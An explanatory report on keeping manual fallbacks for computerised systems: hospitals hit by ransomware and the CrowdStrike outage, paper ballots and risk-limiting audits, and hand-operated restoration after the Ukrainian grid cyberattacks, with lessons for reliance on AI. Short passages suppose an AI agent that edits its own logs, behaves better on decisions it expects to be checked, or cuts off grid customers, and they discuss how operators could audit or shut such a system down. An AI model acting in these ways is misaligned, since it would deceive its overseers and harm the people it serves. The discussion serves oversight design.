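Hospitals attacked with ransomware treated 17% to 24% fewer patients in the first week, and patient numbers recovered within three weeks, according to the abstract of *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (Marginal Revolution, 2026). These figures are averages that include attacks that did little damage, so the drop must have been larger at badly affected hospitals. *Characteristics of short-term acute care hospitals that experienced a ransomware attack* reports that nearly 75% of hospital attacks affected patient care.

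For patients already in hospital when the attack began, the death rate rose by 34–38%. Deaths rose from about three in every 100 Medicare patients to about four, according to SecureWorld's (2024) report on the earlier version. Patients already in hospital are the fairest test because they arrived before anybody knew about the attack. Later arrivals are a different mix, since ambulances take some of the sickest people elsewhere. In the earlier version, the effects were larger in severe attacks and among Black patients.

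*Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* (Straw, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the attacks led to 69 to 76 additional deaths among Medicare patients over the six years, or about one per attack. The true number is probably higher, because most younger patients do not have Medicare and the study covers only people already in hospital. The estimate compares normal care with care during an attack, when hospitals still had a fallback. Patients would presumably have done much worse without one.

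Straw and colleagues reviewed 59 studies from 13 countries that suggest how the deaths might happen. Intensive care staff often leave dose calculations to computers and have to do them by hand during an outage. If nobody notes a patient's allergy on admission, ward staff are unlikely to discover it later. Among hip-fracture patients in one study, the share who developed pressure ulcers in hospital rose from 2.1% before an attack to 3.1% afterwards. The reviewers also collected Reddit posts in which nurses described giving patients bells and whistles because the call buttons had failed. Such accounts help a hospital decide what to prepare for, but they don't show how common each harm is.

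Short outages may do less damage. The WannaCry ransomware disrupted more than 80 British hospitals in 2017, but researchers halted it in under a day. A later analysis found no difference in deaths between the week of the attack and normal weeks.

### How much a neighbouring hospital can absorb

McGlave and colleagues found that the total number of patients treated in each local market hardly fell, so nearby hospitals must have taken in most of the people whom attacked hospitals could not treat. Attacks hit about 4% of American hospitals during the six years but affected one local market in four. The researchers found no evidence of more deaths among patients admitted to nearby hospitals.

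On 1 May 2021 ransomware disabled a San Diego health system whose four hospitals handled about a quarter of the region's inpatients. The disruption lasted four weeks. *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US* (Dameff, Tully and colleagues, 2023) measured the strain on two emergency departments at a neighbouring system that was not attacked, in the four weeks before, during and after the disruption.

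| Neighbouring emergency departments | Before | During | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients per day | 218 | 251 | 239 |
| Ambulance arrivals in four weeks | 1,741 | 2,354 | 1,920 |
| Median wait for a treatment room | 21 minutes | 31 minutes | 23 minutes |
| Patients who left without seeing a clinician | 2.6% | 5.1% | 3.9% |
| Confirmed strokes | 22 | 47 | 28 |

The departments scanned possible stroke patients about as quickly as they had earlier, at a median of 18 minutes after arrival compared with 19 before. Patients with less urgent problems waited longer, and more of them gave up waiting. Patient numbers stayed above their earlier level after the attacked hospitals had recovered, so some of the rise may have had other causes. The study has no comparison city to test this.

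A cardiac arrest study summarised by Straw and colleagues found a much worse result. At hospitals next to an attacked one, the share of patients who survived with good brain function fell from 40% to 4.5%. One survivor among 22 patients would give 4.5%, so the sample was probably small and the exact size of the fall is unreliable. Crowding still plausibly does most harm to people who need treatment within minutes, even if that harm is too rare to show up in national death rates.

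### When every hospital has the same problem

A neighbouring hospital can help only if it is still working. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to millions of Windows machines running Falcon, its program for detecting intruders. The machines crashed, including some in hospitals, and technicians had to repair them one at a time.

Tully, Rao and colleagues were already scanning American hospitals' internet connections every few hours to detect ransomware when the CrowdStrike outage happened. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (2025) counts a hospital as disrupted if far fewer of its systems than usual responded, or if the public connection to its records system stopped responding. It found disruptions at 759 of 2,232 hospitals (34%) at the same time. By comparison, ransomware had reached 163 hospitals in the American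 database in six years.

Of the 1,098 services that failed, the researchers classed 239 as directly relevant to patient care, including some records, imaging and fetal monitoring systems. More than half were either irrelevant to care, such as donation pages, or impossible to identify. Most services returned within six hours, though about 8% were out for more than two days. The scans missed systems that outsiders cannot reach, and they did not measure how many hospitals had to change how they treated patients or how well staff managed without the computers.

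The San Diego ransomware attack affected only one organisation, so ambulances could drive to hospitals run by others. CrowdStrike's error affected hospitals under many owners because they had the same supplier. An ambulance sent from one disrupted hospital to another chosen at random would have reached a second disrupted hospital about a third of the time. Closures also leave fewer hospitals to take patients. If a quarter of a region's hospital capacity closes, the remaining hospitals need to take a third more patients each, and if a third closes, they need to take half as many again. Few hospitals closed completely in July 2024, so these figures illustrate a worse event of the same kind.

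Attacks on one company's cloud storage for radiotherapy data affected more than 40 American health systems, according to *AAPM working group on cybersecurity report 438*, from the American Association of Physicists in Medicine. Yale New Haven Health had more than 200 patients it could not treat for over a week, and it had to transfer patients elsewhere. *Are you ready for a cyberattack?* describes a department that halted treatment at six sites in April 2021 because of an attack on its cloud provider. Two days later, some of its patients began moving to a nearby independent hospital with a closely matched machine. A hospital that hopes to rely on a neighbour needs to know whether the neighbour has compatible equipment and whether it uses the same supplier.

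The CrowdStrike outage is the closest parallel to an AI failure. If most hospitals in a city bought AI tools that ran on the same company's model, a faulty update could affect all of them in the same hour. Paper would then be more useful than beds at a neighbouring hospital, provided the forms were already printed, because networked printers were among the services that failed during the outage.

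### Keeping the skill of working on paper

Some Irish staff had never worked with paper records before the attack. A review of the response found that they risked missing information because the paper forms were laid out differently from the screens they knew. Community staff who still used paper charts adapted quickly. More staff will have no experience of paper as hospitals replace their remaining paper records and older staff retire.

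Training could slow this decay, but hospitals seem to do too little of it. Tully and colleagues say that procedures for working without computers are frequently underprepared. *Resilience against IT attacks in hospitals* reports on a simulated ransomware attack at a German university hospital, which its authors believed was the first IT-outage drill at a large German hospital. Police, disaster agencies and politicians took an interest, and some sent observers. The paper omits some details to avoid helping attackers. If other hospitals are as cautious, outsiders will find it hard to judge how well prepared they are.

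The German exercise tested the crisis team, which is useful because Irish managers lost time working out who could decide what. But it did not test whether a newly qualified nurse can fill in a paper drug chart on a night shift. PwC recommended yearly exercises for the HSE's crisis managers, and others that involve several teams and key functions. Wards could also practise on paper for part of a shift, with the computers still available in case of a mistake. Such short sessions would not reveal the problems of a long outage, so managers need to plan for those separately.

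Losing a single AI tool should be much easier to cope with than losing every computer. If an AI scribe that drafts notes from consultations stops working, doctors can type the notes themselves and still see the patient's history, test results and scans. Nurses can decide which patients to see first without an AI triage tool if they still practise doing so, though doctors and nurses can lose skill at tasks they hand over to AI. The American death rates come from much broader failures, so they probably overstate the danger of losing one AI tool.

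Losing the time that AI scribes save could be more serious, because a clinic that has used that time to book more patients will have too few doctors when the scribe fails.

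## Paper ballots and hand audits in elections

American election officials gave up paper faster than hospitals did. After 2002, many bought voting machines that kept votes only in computer memory, and restoring paper for nearly all voters took about two decades. Elections also use paper differently from hospital wards. The voting machines usually keep working, and paper ballots let people check by hand whether the machines counted correctly, which protects against errors that would otherwise go unnoticed.

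### How voters lost paper and got it back

The 2000 presidential election came down to hand recounts of punch-card ballots in Florida, where many voters had not punched their cards all the way through. By 2002 Congress had allocated about $3 billion in response, according to The Washington Times (2008). The Help America Vote Act of 2002 required every precinct to have at least one machine that disabled voters could use fully. The Congressional Research Service's *The Direct Recording Electronic Voting Machine (DRE) Controversy* explains that only DREs met that requirement at the time. A DRE records each vote directly in computer memory. Some models also printed a paper record, but many did not.

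By 2006, areas with 63% of registered voters had changed their voting system since the 2000 election, according to Election Data Services' *Almost 55 Million, or One-Third of the Nation’s Voters* (2006). About 66 million registered voters lived in areas that used electronic machines.

In 2003, security researchers published several studies of weaknesses in direct-recording electronic (DRE) voting machines. In 2006, New Mexico became the first state to switch back from DREs, according to Pew, when its governor signed a law moving every county to paper ballots read by optical scanners. Florida officials worried that the machines were recording no choice for too many voters, and the state returned to paper in 2008. That year, many Floridians used their third voting system in three presidential elections. Nationally, the share of voters using electronic machines fell from 38% in 2006 to 32% in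 2008.

Progress then slowed. In 2016, one in four registered voters still lived where machines left no paper backup, as Sullivan (2016) reported in *Despite flaws, paperless voting machines remain widespread in the U.S.* Russian cyberattacks on election infrastructure that year made replacement urgent, and over $800 million in federal money helped pay for it, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute. The center estimated that 82% of votes had a paper record in 2016 and 93% in 2020, and it expected about 98% in 2024.

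*United in Security* (Adler, McIsaac and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that 96% of voters will use paper ballots in the November 2026 midterms. The small drop since 2024 probably reflects different ways of estimating. In the Bipartisan Policy Center's edition of the report, 69% of voters would mark a paper ballot by hand and 27% would use a machine that prints one. Votebeat (2025) reports that Louisiana is the only state that does not use paper statewide, and a few mostly rural counties elsewhere lack the money to replace their paperless machines.

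### What makes a count checkable

Suppose a faulty program moves one vote in fifty from one candidate to the other. On a paperless machine, officials who recount the votes read the same altered memory and get the same wrong total. If voters marked paper ballots and a scanner counted them, the program can change the scanner's total but not the ballots.

Ronald Rivest, a cryptographer, and John Wack, of the American standards agency NIST, called a voting system software-independent if an unnoticed software error cannot change the result in a way that nobody could detect (Rivest, 2008, *On the notion of ‘software independence’ in voting systems*). Officials can therefore use programs they don't fully trust, even if those programs contain errors. Rivest's stronger version also requires that officials be able to correct the result without rerunning the election, which paper ballots allow.

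Two European countries gave up voting machines because citizens could not check them. In the Netherlands, hackers showed in 2006 that they could tamper with the machines, and the government imposed a moratorium, according to EDRi's *No e-voting in Germany*. The Brad Blog's *German High Court* (2009) reports that in 2008 the government withdrew approval of the paperless machines and rejected a proposal to develop new ones. Dutch voters have marked paper ballots since then.

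Germany had used electronic voting machines since the 1999 European election. On 3 March 2009 its Federal Constitutional Court ruled that their use in the 2005 parliamentary election had been unconstitutional because voters could not check whether the machines had counted correctly. Citizens must be able to check the essential steps of voting and counting reliably and without special expert knowledge, according to the court's *Judgment of the Second Senate of 3 March 2009* (2009). The court did not order a new election, because it saw no sign that the machines had miscounted.

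Unlike software independence, the German standard requires that ordinary people be able to do the checking. A voting system that relies on a mathematical proof only a cryptographer can follow could be software independent but would fail the German test. Hand counting meets this requirement because anybody can watch a clerk sort ballots into piles.

### How a risk-limiting audit works

A full hand count is easy to understand, but it is slower, costlier and more prone to error than a machine count, according to research cited in ABC News' *Georgia's QR codes for counting votes will remain for midterms* (2026). A risk-limiting audit provides much of a full hand count's protection with a sample of ballots. Officials count by machine, then check randomly chosen ballots by hand until they have strong evidence that the reported winner won.

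Stark (2023), who developed the method, defines it by two guarantees. The audit cannot change the result if the reported winner really won. If the reported winner really lost, the chance that the audit fails to correct the result is at most a limit officials set in advance. A 5% risk limit therefore means that the audit would correct a wrong result at least 95% of the time, not that the announced result has a 5% chance of being wrong.

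The audit has five steps:

1. Officials store the paper ballots securely and write a manifest, which lists every container and how many ballots it holds.
2. Once the machine results are in, people roll dice in public. Georgia and Texas both use 20 ten-sided dice.
3. A program turns the 20 digits into a list of ballots to pull, such as the 214th ballot in box 37. Observers can run the same program with the same digits to check the list.
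4. Election workers find those ballots and read them by hand.
5. They calculate how strong the evidence is and either stop or draw more ballots. If the evidence never becomes strong enough, they count every ballot by hand, and that count decides the result.

The dice come after the machine count so that nobody can alter the results and leave the sampled ballots alone.

In the simplest version, ballot polling, auditors look only at the paper. They only need to be able to draw at random from all the ballots (Huang, Rivest and colleagues, 2020). The arithmetic works like a series of bets. Suppose the machines reported that one of two candidates won by 55% to 45%, a margin of 10 points. The auditors start with an imaginary dollar and, for each ballot they draw, bet a tenth of their money that it is for the reported winner. A ballot for the winner multiplies their money by 1.1, and a ballot for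 the loser multiplies it by 0.9.

If the race was really a tie, the bets are fair, and someone who starts with $1 and makes fair bets has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20. If the reported winner lost, the chance is smaller. Auditors who stop only when they reach $20 therefore have a risk limit of 5%.

If the reported result is right, the money grows. Of 600 ballots, about 330 should be for the winner and 270 for the loser, and 1.1³³⁰ × 0.9²⁷⁰ is about 20.2, just enough to stop. For margin *m* and risk limit *α*, the average number of ballots is roughly

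2 ln(1/*α*) / *m*²

With a 5% risk limit, auditors need to check about 600 ballots for a 10-point margin and 60,000 for a 1-point margin. The number hardly depends on how many people voted.

Auditors need far fewer ballots if the scanner kept a record of how it read each one, because they can compare each ballot they draw with its record. Suppose again that the reported margin was 10 points. The worst single error, recording a loser's vote as the winner's, shifts the margin by two votes, so if the reported winner lost, at least 5% of the records must be wrong. The chance that 59 random ballots would all match their records is then at most 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%. Officials' methods add a small allowance for clerical errors, which gives the comparison figures below. The margin in the last row is close to Georgia's in the 2020 presidential election.

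| Reported margin | Ballots to draw, polling | Ballots to draw, comparing each with its record |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 600 | 60 |
| 5 points | 2,400 | 125 |
| 1 point | 60,000 | 620 |
| 0.25 points | 960,000 | 2,500 |

Georgia uses a third method, batch comparison. Workers hand-count whole batches of ballots and compare each total with the machine's total for that batch. They don't have to find single ballots or match them to records, but they handle many more ballots. Stark reports that Georgia's 2022 audit covered more than 231,000 ballot cards. He calculates that a newer method, which uses batch totals in place of missing individual records, would have needed about 1,300.

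### Georgia's hand count of 2020

Georgia replaced its paperless voting machines before the 2020 election. The presidential margin was so small that the state's first risk-limiting audit became a hand count of every vote for president, about five million. Counties finished in about a week. The hand count gave Joe Biden 2,475,141 votes and Donald Trump 2,462,857 (Ozimek, 2020, *Trump Campaign Disputes Georgia Hand Count Audit*).

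Georgia's statewide audit confirmed that Biden had won (Scanlan, 2020, *Statewide audit results reaffirm Biden winner in Georgia*). His lead shrank, partly because workers found ballots that several counties had left out of their machine totals, the kind of error that paper records are meant to catch.

The hand count covered only one contest, a small part of what the machines normally count. Georgia's May 2026 primary had 1,785 contests. German election workers count the whole national vote by hand on election night, but each voter there casts only two votes. How much of the machines' work a hand count can replace therefore depends on the length of the ballot, and American ballots are long.

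An audit can give people good evidence, but some will reject it. Trump's campaign disputed Georgia's 2020 hand count when it came out, and the state's legislators were still arguing about his claims in 2026. The Brennan Center wrote that the count dispelled conspiracy theories about Georgia's machines, which seems too optimistic.

### The midterms of November 2026

Georgia ran 20 audits after the 2026 midterms, covering six statewide races and all 14 congressional seats. Brad Raffensperger, the state's top election official, told reporters that the audits were not really needed but that he wanted the public to be sure, according to WSB-TV's *Georgia election 2026* (2026). Workers counted 600 batches containing 1,050,204 ballots, with a 5% risk limit. The hand count matched the machines on 99.98% of the votes checked, according to Focal News' *Georgia's Largest-Ever Risk-Limiting Audit Confirms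 2026 Midterm Results With 99.98% Match* (2026). Officials attributed the mismatches, about 300 in 1.5 million votes, to ordinary hand-counting errors.

Colorado's secretary of state announced that the state's audit found no discrepancies, according to Focal News' *Colorado's Post-Election Audit Confirms 2026 Midterm Results, Secretary of State Says* (2026).

Texas began its first mandatory audit in the same month, under a 2021 law that took effect for statewide elections after August 2026. The audited races included the one for US Senate, which the Democrat James Talarico had won by 12 points, according to *Texas launches audit of Senate race results after Democratic sweep* (Radcliffe, 2026). At a 5% risk limit, ballot polling would need only about 400 ballots to confirm a margin that large. Counties were still reviewing their ballots on 20 November.

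Some conservatives dismissed the Texas audit. The former television correspondent Lara Logan called it "worse than useless" because it looks at only a fraction of the votes, and the podcaster Joe Oltmann wrote that "a dice roll is not an audit". Checking more ballots would add little evidence when the margin is 12 points. But a voter who does not follow the statistics has to trust somebody who does, which was the German court's worry. Logan also wanted officials to check whether the voters were eligible. Officials use voter lists and signature checks for that, since a risk-limiting audit takes the ballots in the box as given.

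### When the paper is wrong

A hand audit is reliable only if the paper ballots record what voters chose. Georgia's voters make their choices on a touch screen, which prints a ballot with a QR code and a list of the choices in text. The scanner counts votes from the code, which voters cannot read. A hand audit uses the text, so auditors would notice if the code and the text disagreed often enough to affect the result. But if the machine printed the wrong candidate in both places, only the voter could catch the error.

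Voters often miss errors on machine-printed ballots. *Can Voters Detect Malicious Manipulation of Ballot Marking Devices?* (Bernhard et al., 2020) describes a realistic polling place where 241 participants used machines altered to print one wrong choice on every ballot. Without prompting, 40% of participants looked over their ballots, and 6.6% told a poll worker about the error. More participants reported it when poll workers asked them to check the printout or when they had a written list of the candidates they meant to choose. Bernhard and colleagues doubted that even these measures would be enough in a close election.

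If an attacker changed 2,000 of 100,000 machine-marked ballots, the margin would shift by four points. At a reporting rate of 6.6%, about 130 voters would complain, and officials would have to work out whether those voters had pressed the wrong button. An audit would then confirm the false result, because the paper ballots themselves would be wrong. Voters who mark ballots by hand avoid this problem, though some disabled voters need the machines to vote without help.

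Georgia's legislature had banned counting votes from QR codes starting in July 2026, but it found no replacement in time and in June postponed the ban to 2028. The same law requires a hand recount of some statewide races if the margin is within half a percentage point. In October the director of the state election board asked the federal government to prohibit QR-code counting, as Groves (2026) reported in *Georgia board asks Trump administration to investigate voting machines*. The federal government had also begun to press states to accept hand-marked ballots. In July it made this a condition of certain anti-terrorism grants, according to a Reuters report quoted in Senate Democrats' *Trump Has Been Actively Undermining American Elections for Months* (2026).

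### Why the practice survives

Election workers get regular practice at checking ballots by hand, unlike hospital staff who see a paper chart once in a career. County staff in Georgia read ballots by hand to audit the November 2025 election, the May 2026 primary and the November 2026 midterms. In the 2025 audit, 351 of 355 batches had no deviation, according to the Georgia Secretary of State. As Walker (2026) explains in *Here's how we know the election results will be accurate*, audits are an ordinary part of every American election, so officials can hold one without implying that anything went wrong.

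The people who check the results are also independent of the voting machines and often of one another. Counties count the ballots, and every state lets members of the public or party representatives observe, according to Adler and colleagues. Federal law requires officials to keep ballots for 22 months, long enough for a recount or an investigation. More people have an interest in testing this fallback than most others. Losing candidates, for example, have a strong reason to look for mistakes, and courts can order officials to open the ballot boxes.

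Georgia also has a second program re-read the scanned images of its ballots. In the May 2026 primary, the program checked 2,081,900 ballot cards and found 159 discrepancies, according to the Georgia Secretary of State's *Ballot Image Audit Proves Georgia Elections are Most Accurate in Nation* (2026). This method covers every contest at low cost, but the images come from the same scanners that count the votes, so an attacker who controlled a scanner might alter both the images and the count. The hand audit avoids this weakness because people read the paper ballots directly.

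Money and outside support are less secure. In the Brennan Center's April 2026 survey of local election officials, 75% said their state or local governments had not provided extra resources to make up for federal cuts to election security. Verified Voting, a non-profit that campaigns for paper ballots, reports in its *Election Security News* that the president has also fired the commissioners of the federal Election Assistance Commission, which oversees the testing of voting equipment. The group is opposing bills in several states that would allow or expand internet voting. A ballot returned over the internet leaves no paper record that the voter has checked, so those bills could bring back the paperless voting that states spent two decades replacing.

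### Which AI decisions people could audit this way

Officials can audit an election because voters, rather than the counting machine, make the record, and because a person reading a ballot can usually tell how it should be counted. Some decisions made by AI systems also have a record that the system didn't make and a right answer that a person can usually identify.

A benefits office that uses AI to decide claims still has each claimant's form and payslips. At the end of the month, staff could roll dice to choose claims and decide them again without seeing the AI system's answers. If 1% or more of the decisions were wrong, a sample of 299 would include an error at least 95% of the time, whether the office had handled 10,000 claims or 10 million. Choosing the claims after the system had decided them would also prevent it from being more accurate on the ones staff would check.

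Such an audit would protect individuals less well than it protects an election. A few misread ballots don't matter if the same candidate still wins, but every wrongly refused claim harms somebody. Staff would learn roughly how often the system makes mistakes without finding most of the people affected, so claimants would still need a way to appeal.

If a clinic that uses an AI scribe keeps the audio of a consultation, a reviewer can check the scribe's note against it. If the clinic deletes the audio, perhaps to protect patients' privacy, the note is the only record, like the vote count stored in a paperless voting machine. Having doctors sign the notes helps only if they read them, and the experiment with altered ballots gives reason to doubt that they always will.

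Loan decisions are harder to audit than vote counts because a bank may never learn which decisions were right. It can check whether its AI system followed the lending rules, but it does not find out whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. It could estimate how many would have repaid by lending to a small random sample of them and accepting the losses.

The hardest case is an AI agent that runs a computer network and writes its own logs. If the agent can edit the logs, they are no better as evidence than the memory of a paperless voting machine. Its operators could record every command on a separate computer that the agent cannot reach, but they would still be checking commands after they had run. Election officials have weeks to check a result before the winner takes office, while the operators of a power grid may have minutes to stop a harmful command.

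## Hand-operated substations in Ukraine's power grid

On 23 December 2015, operators at three Ukrainian electricity companies watched intruders use the companies' control systems to switch off the power. The operators could not regain remote control, so technicians drove to the substations and switched the power back on by hand. Everyone had electricity again within about six hours. It was the first publicly confirmed blackout caused by a cyberattack.

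The three companies carry electricity from the high-voltage network through substations to homes and businesses. Circuit breakers (heavy switches) in the substations can disconnect a line. Dispatchers in a control centre normally open and close these breakers from their screens, using a remote control system known as SCADA.

### How the operators lost their screens

The intruders probably got in through emails with infected Word and Excel attachments. They may have sent the first as early as May 2014, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022). They then stole staff passwords and moved from the office network to the control network, which required only a username and password. The most detailed early account is *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by SANS, a security training institute, and E-ISAC, the North American electricity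 industry's centre for sharing warnings. It describes how the intruders had to learn a different control system at each of three companies.

The attack began at about 3.30 p.m. At the company serving Chernivtsi, in the west, operators saw their cursors move across the screen and open breakers. The company serving the Kyiv region lost substations at almost the same moment, and a third company, in Prykarpattia, lost them about half an hour later. *Inside the Ukrainian hack that put U.S. grid on high alert* (Sobczak and Behr, 2016) reports that the intruders also changed passwords so that operators could not log back in.

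At 4.10 p.m. staff at one company disabled an administrator account that the intruders were using, but the intruders continued with a second one. According to *Ukraine Cyber-Induced Power Outage* (Whitehead, Owens and colleagues, 2017), staff then shut down the whole control system and finally the remote connection. Another company blocked remote access in time to save only one substation. The attack lasted about an hour.

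The intruders also tried to slow the recovery. They corrupted the devices that pass commands from the control centre to the substations, so dispatchers could not have closed the breakers remotely even if their computers had worked. They wiped computers and set backup power supplies to switch off. Thousands of automated calls from foreign numbers jammed the telephone lines.

Investigators disagree about the purpose of the calls. SANS and E-ISAC thought the attackers mainly wanted to frustrate customers. But the Kyiv company said the calls slowed its response, because staff without screens needed customers to tell them where the power was out. The company's account is better evidence of the calls' effect, whatever their purpose. British benefits staff and Irish hospitals could use the telephone when their computers were down, but the attackers in Ukraine had planned to deny the company that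 option.

A team from several American agencies interviewed staff at six Ukrainian organisations and found that the attack affected about 225,000 customers, according to *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* (2016), an alert from the American government's cybersecurity agency, CISA. An earlier figure of 80,000 covered only the Kyiv company. In 2021 the American government blamed Russian state hackers for the attack.

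The number of substations lost is less certain. SANS and E-ISAC gave at least 27 across the three companies but thought the true figure was higher, and the Kyiv company alone had reported losing 30. Idaho National Laboratory later put the total at about 53.

### How crews restored the power

The companies disconnected their control systems so that the intruders could not open the breakers again. Field staff went to the substations, switched them from automatic to manual mode and closed the breakers. The Kyiv company had restored power to all its customers by 6.56 p.m., about three and a half hours after the attack began, according to SANS's *Confirmation of a Coordinated Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid*. The three companies took between three and six hours to restore service. Whitehead and colleagues describe manual operation as the only way they could do so.

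Customers had normal service that evening, but in late February 2016 all three companies were still running under constraints and could not yet operate their breakers remotely. Sobczak and Behr attribute the months in manual mode to a lack of trust in the networks. The manufacturer also could not repair the devices with corrupted software.

Running a grid by hand for months takes many more people. Keeping one person at a substation at all hours requires about four staff on 40-hour weeks, so 53 substations would need more than 200. A company can avoid most of that labour by sending someone only when a breaker needs switching, but then the switching has to wait until they arrive.

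### Why working by hand was enough

A distribution grid can keep electricity flowing without a computer because a closed breaker stays closed until something opens it. SANS's analyst had seen many utilities temporarily lose their control systems without any customer losing power. The Ukrainian crews had to do most of their manual work only once, whereas a hospital working on paper has to do extra work for every blood test. This largely explains how a manual fallback could restore the whole service within hours, while Asahi's telephone and fax orders never matched normal sales.

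Restoring power also depended on breakers that people could still operate on site. The companies' automation let them control breakers remotely at many substations, which SANS and E-ISAC thought was part of what attracted the attackers. But the companies had added remote control to older equipment without removing the local controls.

The crews had to know what to do, and frequent blackouts had probably kept them in practice. Many Ukrainians lived with electricity rationing for much of the decade after independence, and the two mostly rural areas were used to losing power. Hospitals and important government buildings routinely kept generators. The day of the attack was also unusually warm, with temperatures rising above 10°C in much of the country compared with a December average of about −2°C in Kyiv, so a few hours without electricity were unlikely to endanger lives.

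Above all, the attack was small enough for the available crews. If a crew needed an hour and a half for each substation, including the drive, 14 crews could deal with 53 substations in just under six hours. If the attackers had opened breakers at 500 substations, the same crews would have needed more than two days without rest, and finishing in six hours would have taken 125 crews. The companies have not published their crew numbers, so these figures only illustrate how quickly a larger attack could exhaust surge capacity.

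SANS warned at the time that utilities more dependent on automation might not be able to restore large parts of their systems by hand.

### An attacker who expects manual recovery

In March 2016, nine months before hackers struck Ukraine again, SANS and E-ISAC predicted that the attackers would adapt. The two organizations advised utilities to lock away clean copies of their protection settings and to review restoration plans in case the next attack damaged equipment.

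Just before midnight on 17 December 2016, a substation of Ukrenergo, the national transmission company, lost power, and about a fifth of Kyiv went dark. This time malicious software sent the commands to the breakers automatically, instead of people moving cursors. Ukrenergo switched to manual mode and began restoring power within 30 minutes, according to Slowik (2018). The outage lasted just over an hour, so it looked like a smaller version of the 2015 attack.

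In 2019 Joe Slowik, then at the security company Dragos, argued that the attackers had meant to damage equipment as well as cut the power. After cutting the power and making the control computers unusable, they tried to disable some of the protective relays, which detect dangerous currents and trip breakers before the current can damage equipment. Slowik thinks they expected staff to restore the supply by hand as fast as possible, as crews had done in 2015. The staff would then have reconnected equipment that had lost part of its protection, and a surge could have damaged it. The outage might then have lasted months instead of hours while the company found replacements.

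Nobody can confirm this from what happened, because the relay step failed. The attackers made errors in their code and reached fewer systems than they intended, according to SecurityWeek's *Russian Hackers Behind Ukraine Power Outage May Have Sought More Damage*. Slowik infers their purpose from the order of the steps, and acknowledges that other safeguards in the transmission system might have prevented the damage even if the relays had stopped working. In its first analysis, *CRASHOVERRIDE* (2017), his company Dragos expected the software to cause outages of hours or perhaps a few days, but not weeks, partly because operators could switch to manual control.

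A less alarming explanation is that the attackers, who were already deleting files to slow the recovery, disabled the relays to delay it further. Slowik's reading is still the safer one to plan for, because mistakenly reconnecting unprotected equipment could do far more harm than taking the time to check it first.

However, if checking added an hour at each substation, the 14 crews in the earlier example would need about nine and a half hours for 53 substations instead of six. An attacker can therefore prolong a blackout just by making a company suspect its own equipment. The company can reduce that delay by deciding beforehand which checks matter and keeping the correct settings where crews can reach them without the network.

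Attacks continued after Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022. The table draws on *A Tale of Two Industroyers*, by Salazar, Castro and colleagues, and the accounts above.

| Date | How attackers tried to cut the power | Result |
|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | Took over operators' control systems | About 225,000 customers lost power for up to six hours |
| December 2016 | Ran software that opened breakers automatically | A fifth of Kyiv lost power for just over an hour |
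| April 2022 | Planted a newer version of that software | Operators found it, and it caused no known blackout |
| October 2022 | Misused a utility's control system during missile strikes | A blackout |

The Record reported that in the October attack, the hacking group Sandworm interfered with breakers that protected electrical equipment. Missile strikes make manual recovery harder, because crews may have to travel under fire to substations that no longer have a working breaker to close. In that case, spare equipment and repair teams matter more than hand controls.

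### What American policy made of the lesson

SANS and E-ISAC saw nothing in the attackers' methods that would work only in Ukraine. They urged utilities to rehearse cutting off remote access, prepare to run on manual control alone, and arrange for spare parts from other companies. They also suggested preparing to run parts of the grid as separate islands while engineers repaired the rest.

The U.S. Congress also considered keeping simpler equipment. In 2016 a Senate committee held a hearing on the Securing Energy Infrastructure Act, a bill that proposed studying whether analog devices and hand-operated controls could protect the most critical parts of the grid. Congress passed a version in 2019 as section 5726 of its annual defence act. The plan was a two-year pilot programme in which the national laboratories and volunteer companies would evaluate ways to isolate and defend control systems,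 according to *Senate Report 116-71*.

The law led to a task force of grid owners, manufacturers, laboratories and officials. Its tasks included evaluating control-system technology and identifying new categories of vulnerability, according to the Department of Energy's *Securing Energy Infrastructure Executive Task Force*. The department later promoted the resulting list of vulnerability categories and a reference architecture, a model layout for designing secure control networks. Industrial Cyber's *DOE highlights work carried out by SEI ETF* reported that an international standards body had begun adapting the layout for its own security standards.

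These products are useful, but they mainly help companies secure digital systems and would not help a crew restore power after those systems had failed. The law therefore seems to have done little for its original idea, at least in public. An earlier version of the bill, in the U.S. Senate's *Senate Report 115-246*, required a final report on whether each method was feasible, but it also shielded from disclosure the information that companies shared with the programme. If a laboratory did test hand-operated controls, other utilities may not have learned much from the test.

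Later American policy has focused on detecting intruders sooner. A new reliability standard requires utilities to monitor activity inside their control networks, according to Phil Tonkin in Dragos' *10 Years Since the First Ukraine Power Grid Attack*. Tonkin, who managed grid protection at the utility National Grid in 2015, considers the industry much better prepared now, but he notes that dispatchers still need remote access to substations and that the groups behind the Ukrainian attacks have also turned to other regions.

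The emphasis on monitoring is reasonable, because monitoring can prevent blackouts that crews would otherwise have to repair. But it protects the main system and does not maintain the manual fallback. The grid is also becoming more digital and connected. The White House's *Energy Modernization Cybersecurity Implementation Plan* (2024) welcomed this change for its efficiency but warned of the added risk.

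A utility that can operate every breaker remotely has less reason to employ technicians near each substation, or to pay for local controls when it replaces old equipment. It could cheaply measure how much its ability to operate breakers by hand has declined. Once a year, it could send the crew on duty to a few randomly chosen substations and record how long they take to operate the breakers without help from the control centre.

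### If an AI system operates the breakers

A grid company might one day let an AI agent operate breakers. If the agent began cutting off customers, the operators would face much the same problem as in 2015, because the harmful commands would come through the company's own system with valid passwords. Disabling one account might not be enough, as the Ukrainian operators found. After the attack, CISA advised companies to prepare plans that assume the control system is "actively working counter to the safe operation of the process", which applies equally well to a misbehaving AI agent.

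Hand controls also make it easier to switch off an AI system. The Ukrainian companies could shut down their control systems during the attack because crews were able to run the substations by hand. A company without such crews might hesitate too long before shutting its systems down.

AI could help attackers more than it helps the crews. Whitehead and colleagues concluded that parts of the 2015 attack must have needed a team of people, who worked through at least 17 local dispatch centres after months of study. If AI agents could do that work, a similar group might attack dozens of companies on the same day, but the number of technicians who can drive to a substation would not change.

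Manual recovery would also be less complete if AI balanced supply and demand by adjusting thousands of batteries and solar installations every few seconds. Crews could still reconnect a line, but they could not make those adjustments by hand, so the company might have to limit power use until the software was safe again. If the whole grid had gone dead, crews would also have to restart it in a careful order. That is much harder than reconnecting a region to a network that is still running, as the Ukrainian crews did.

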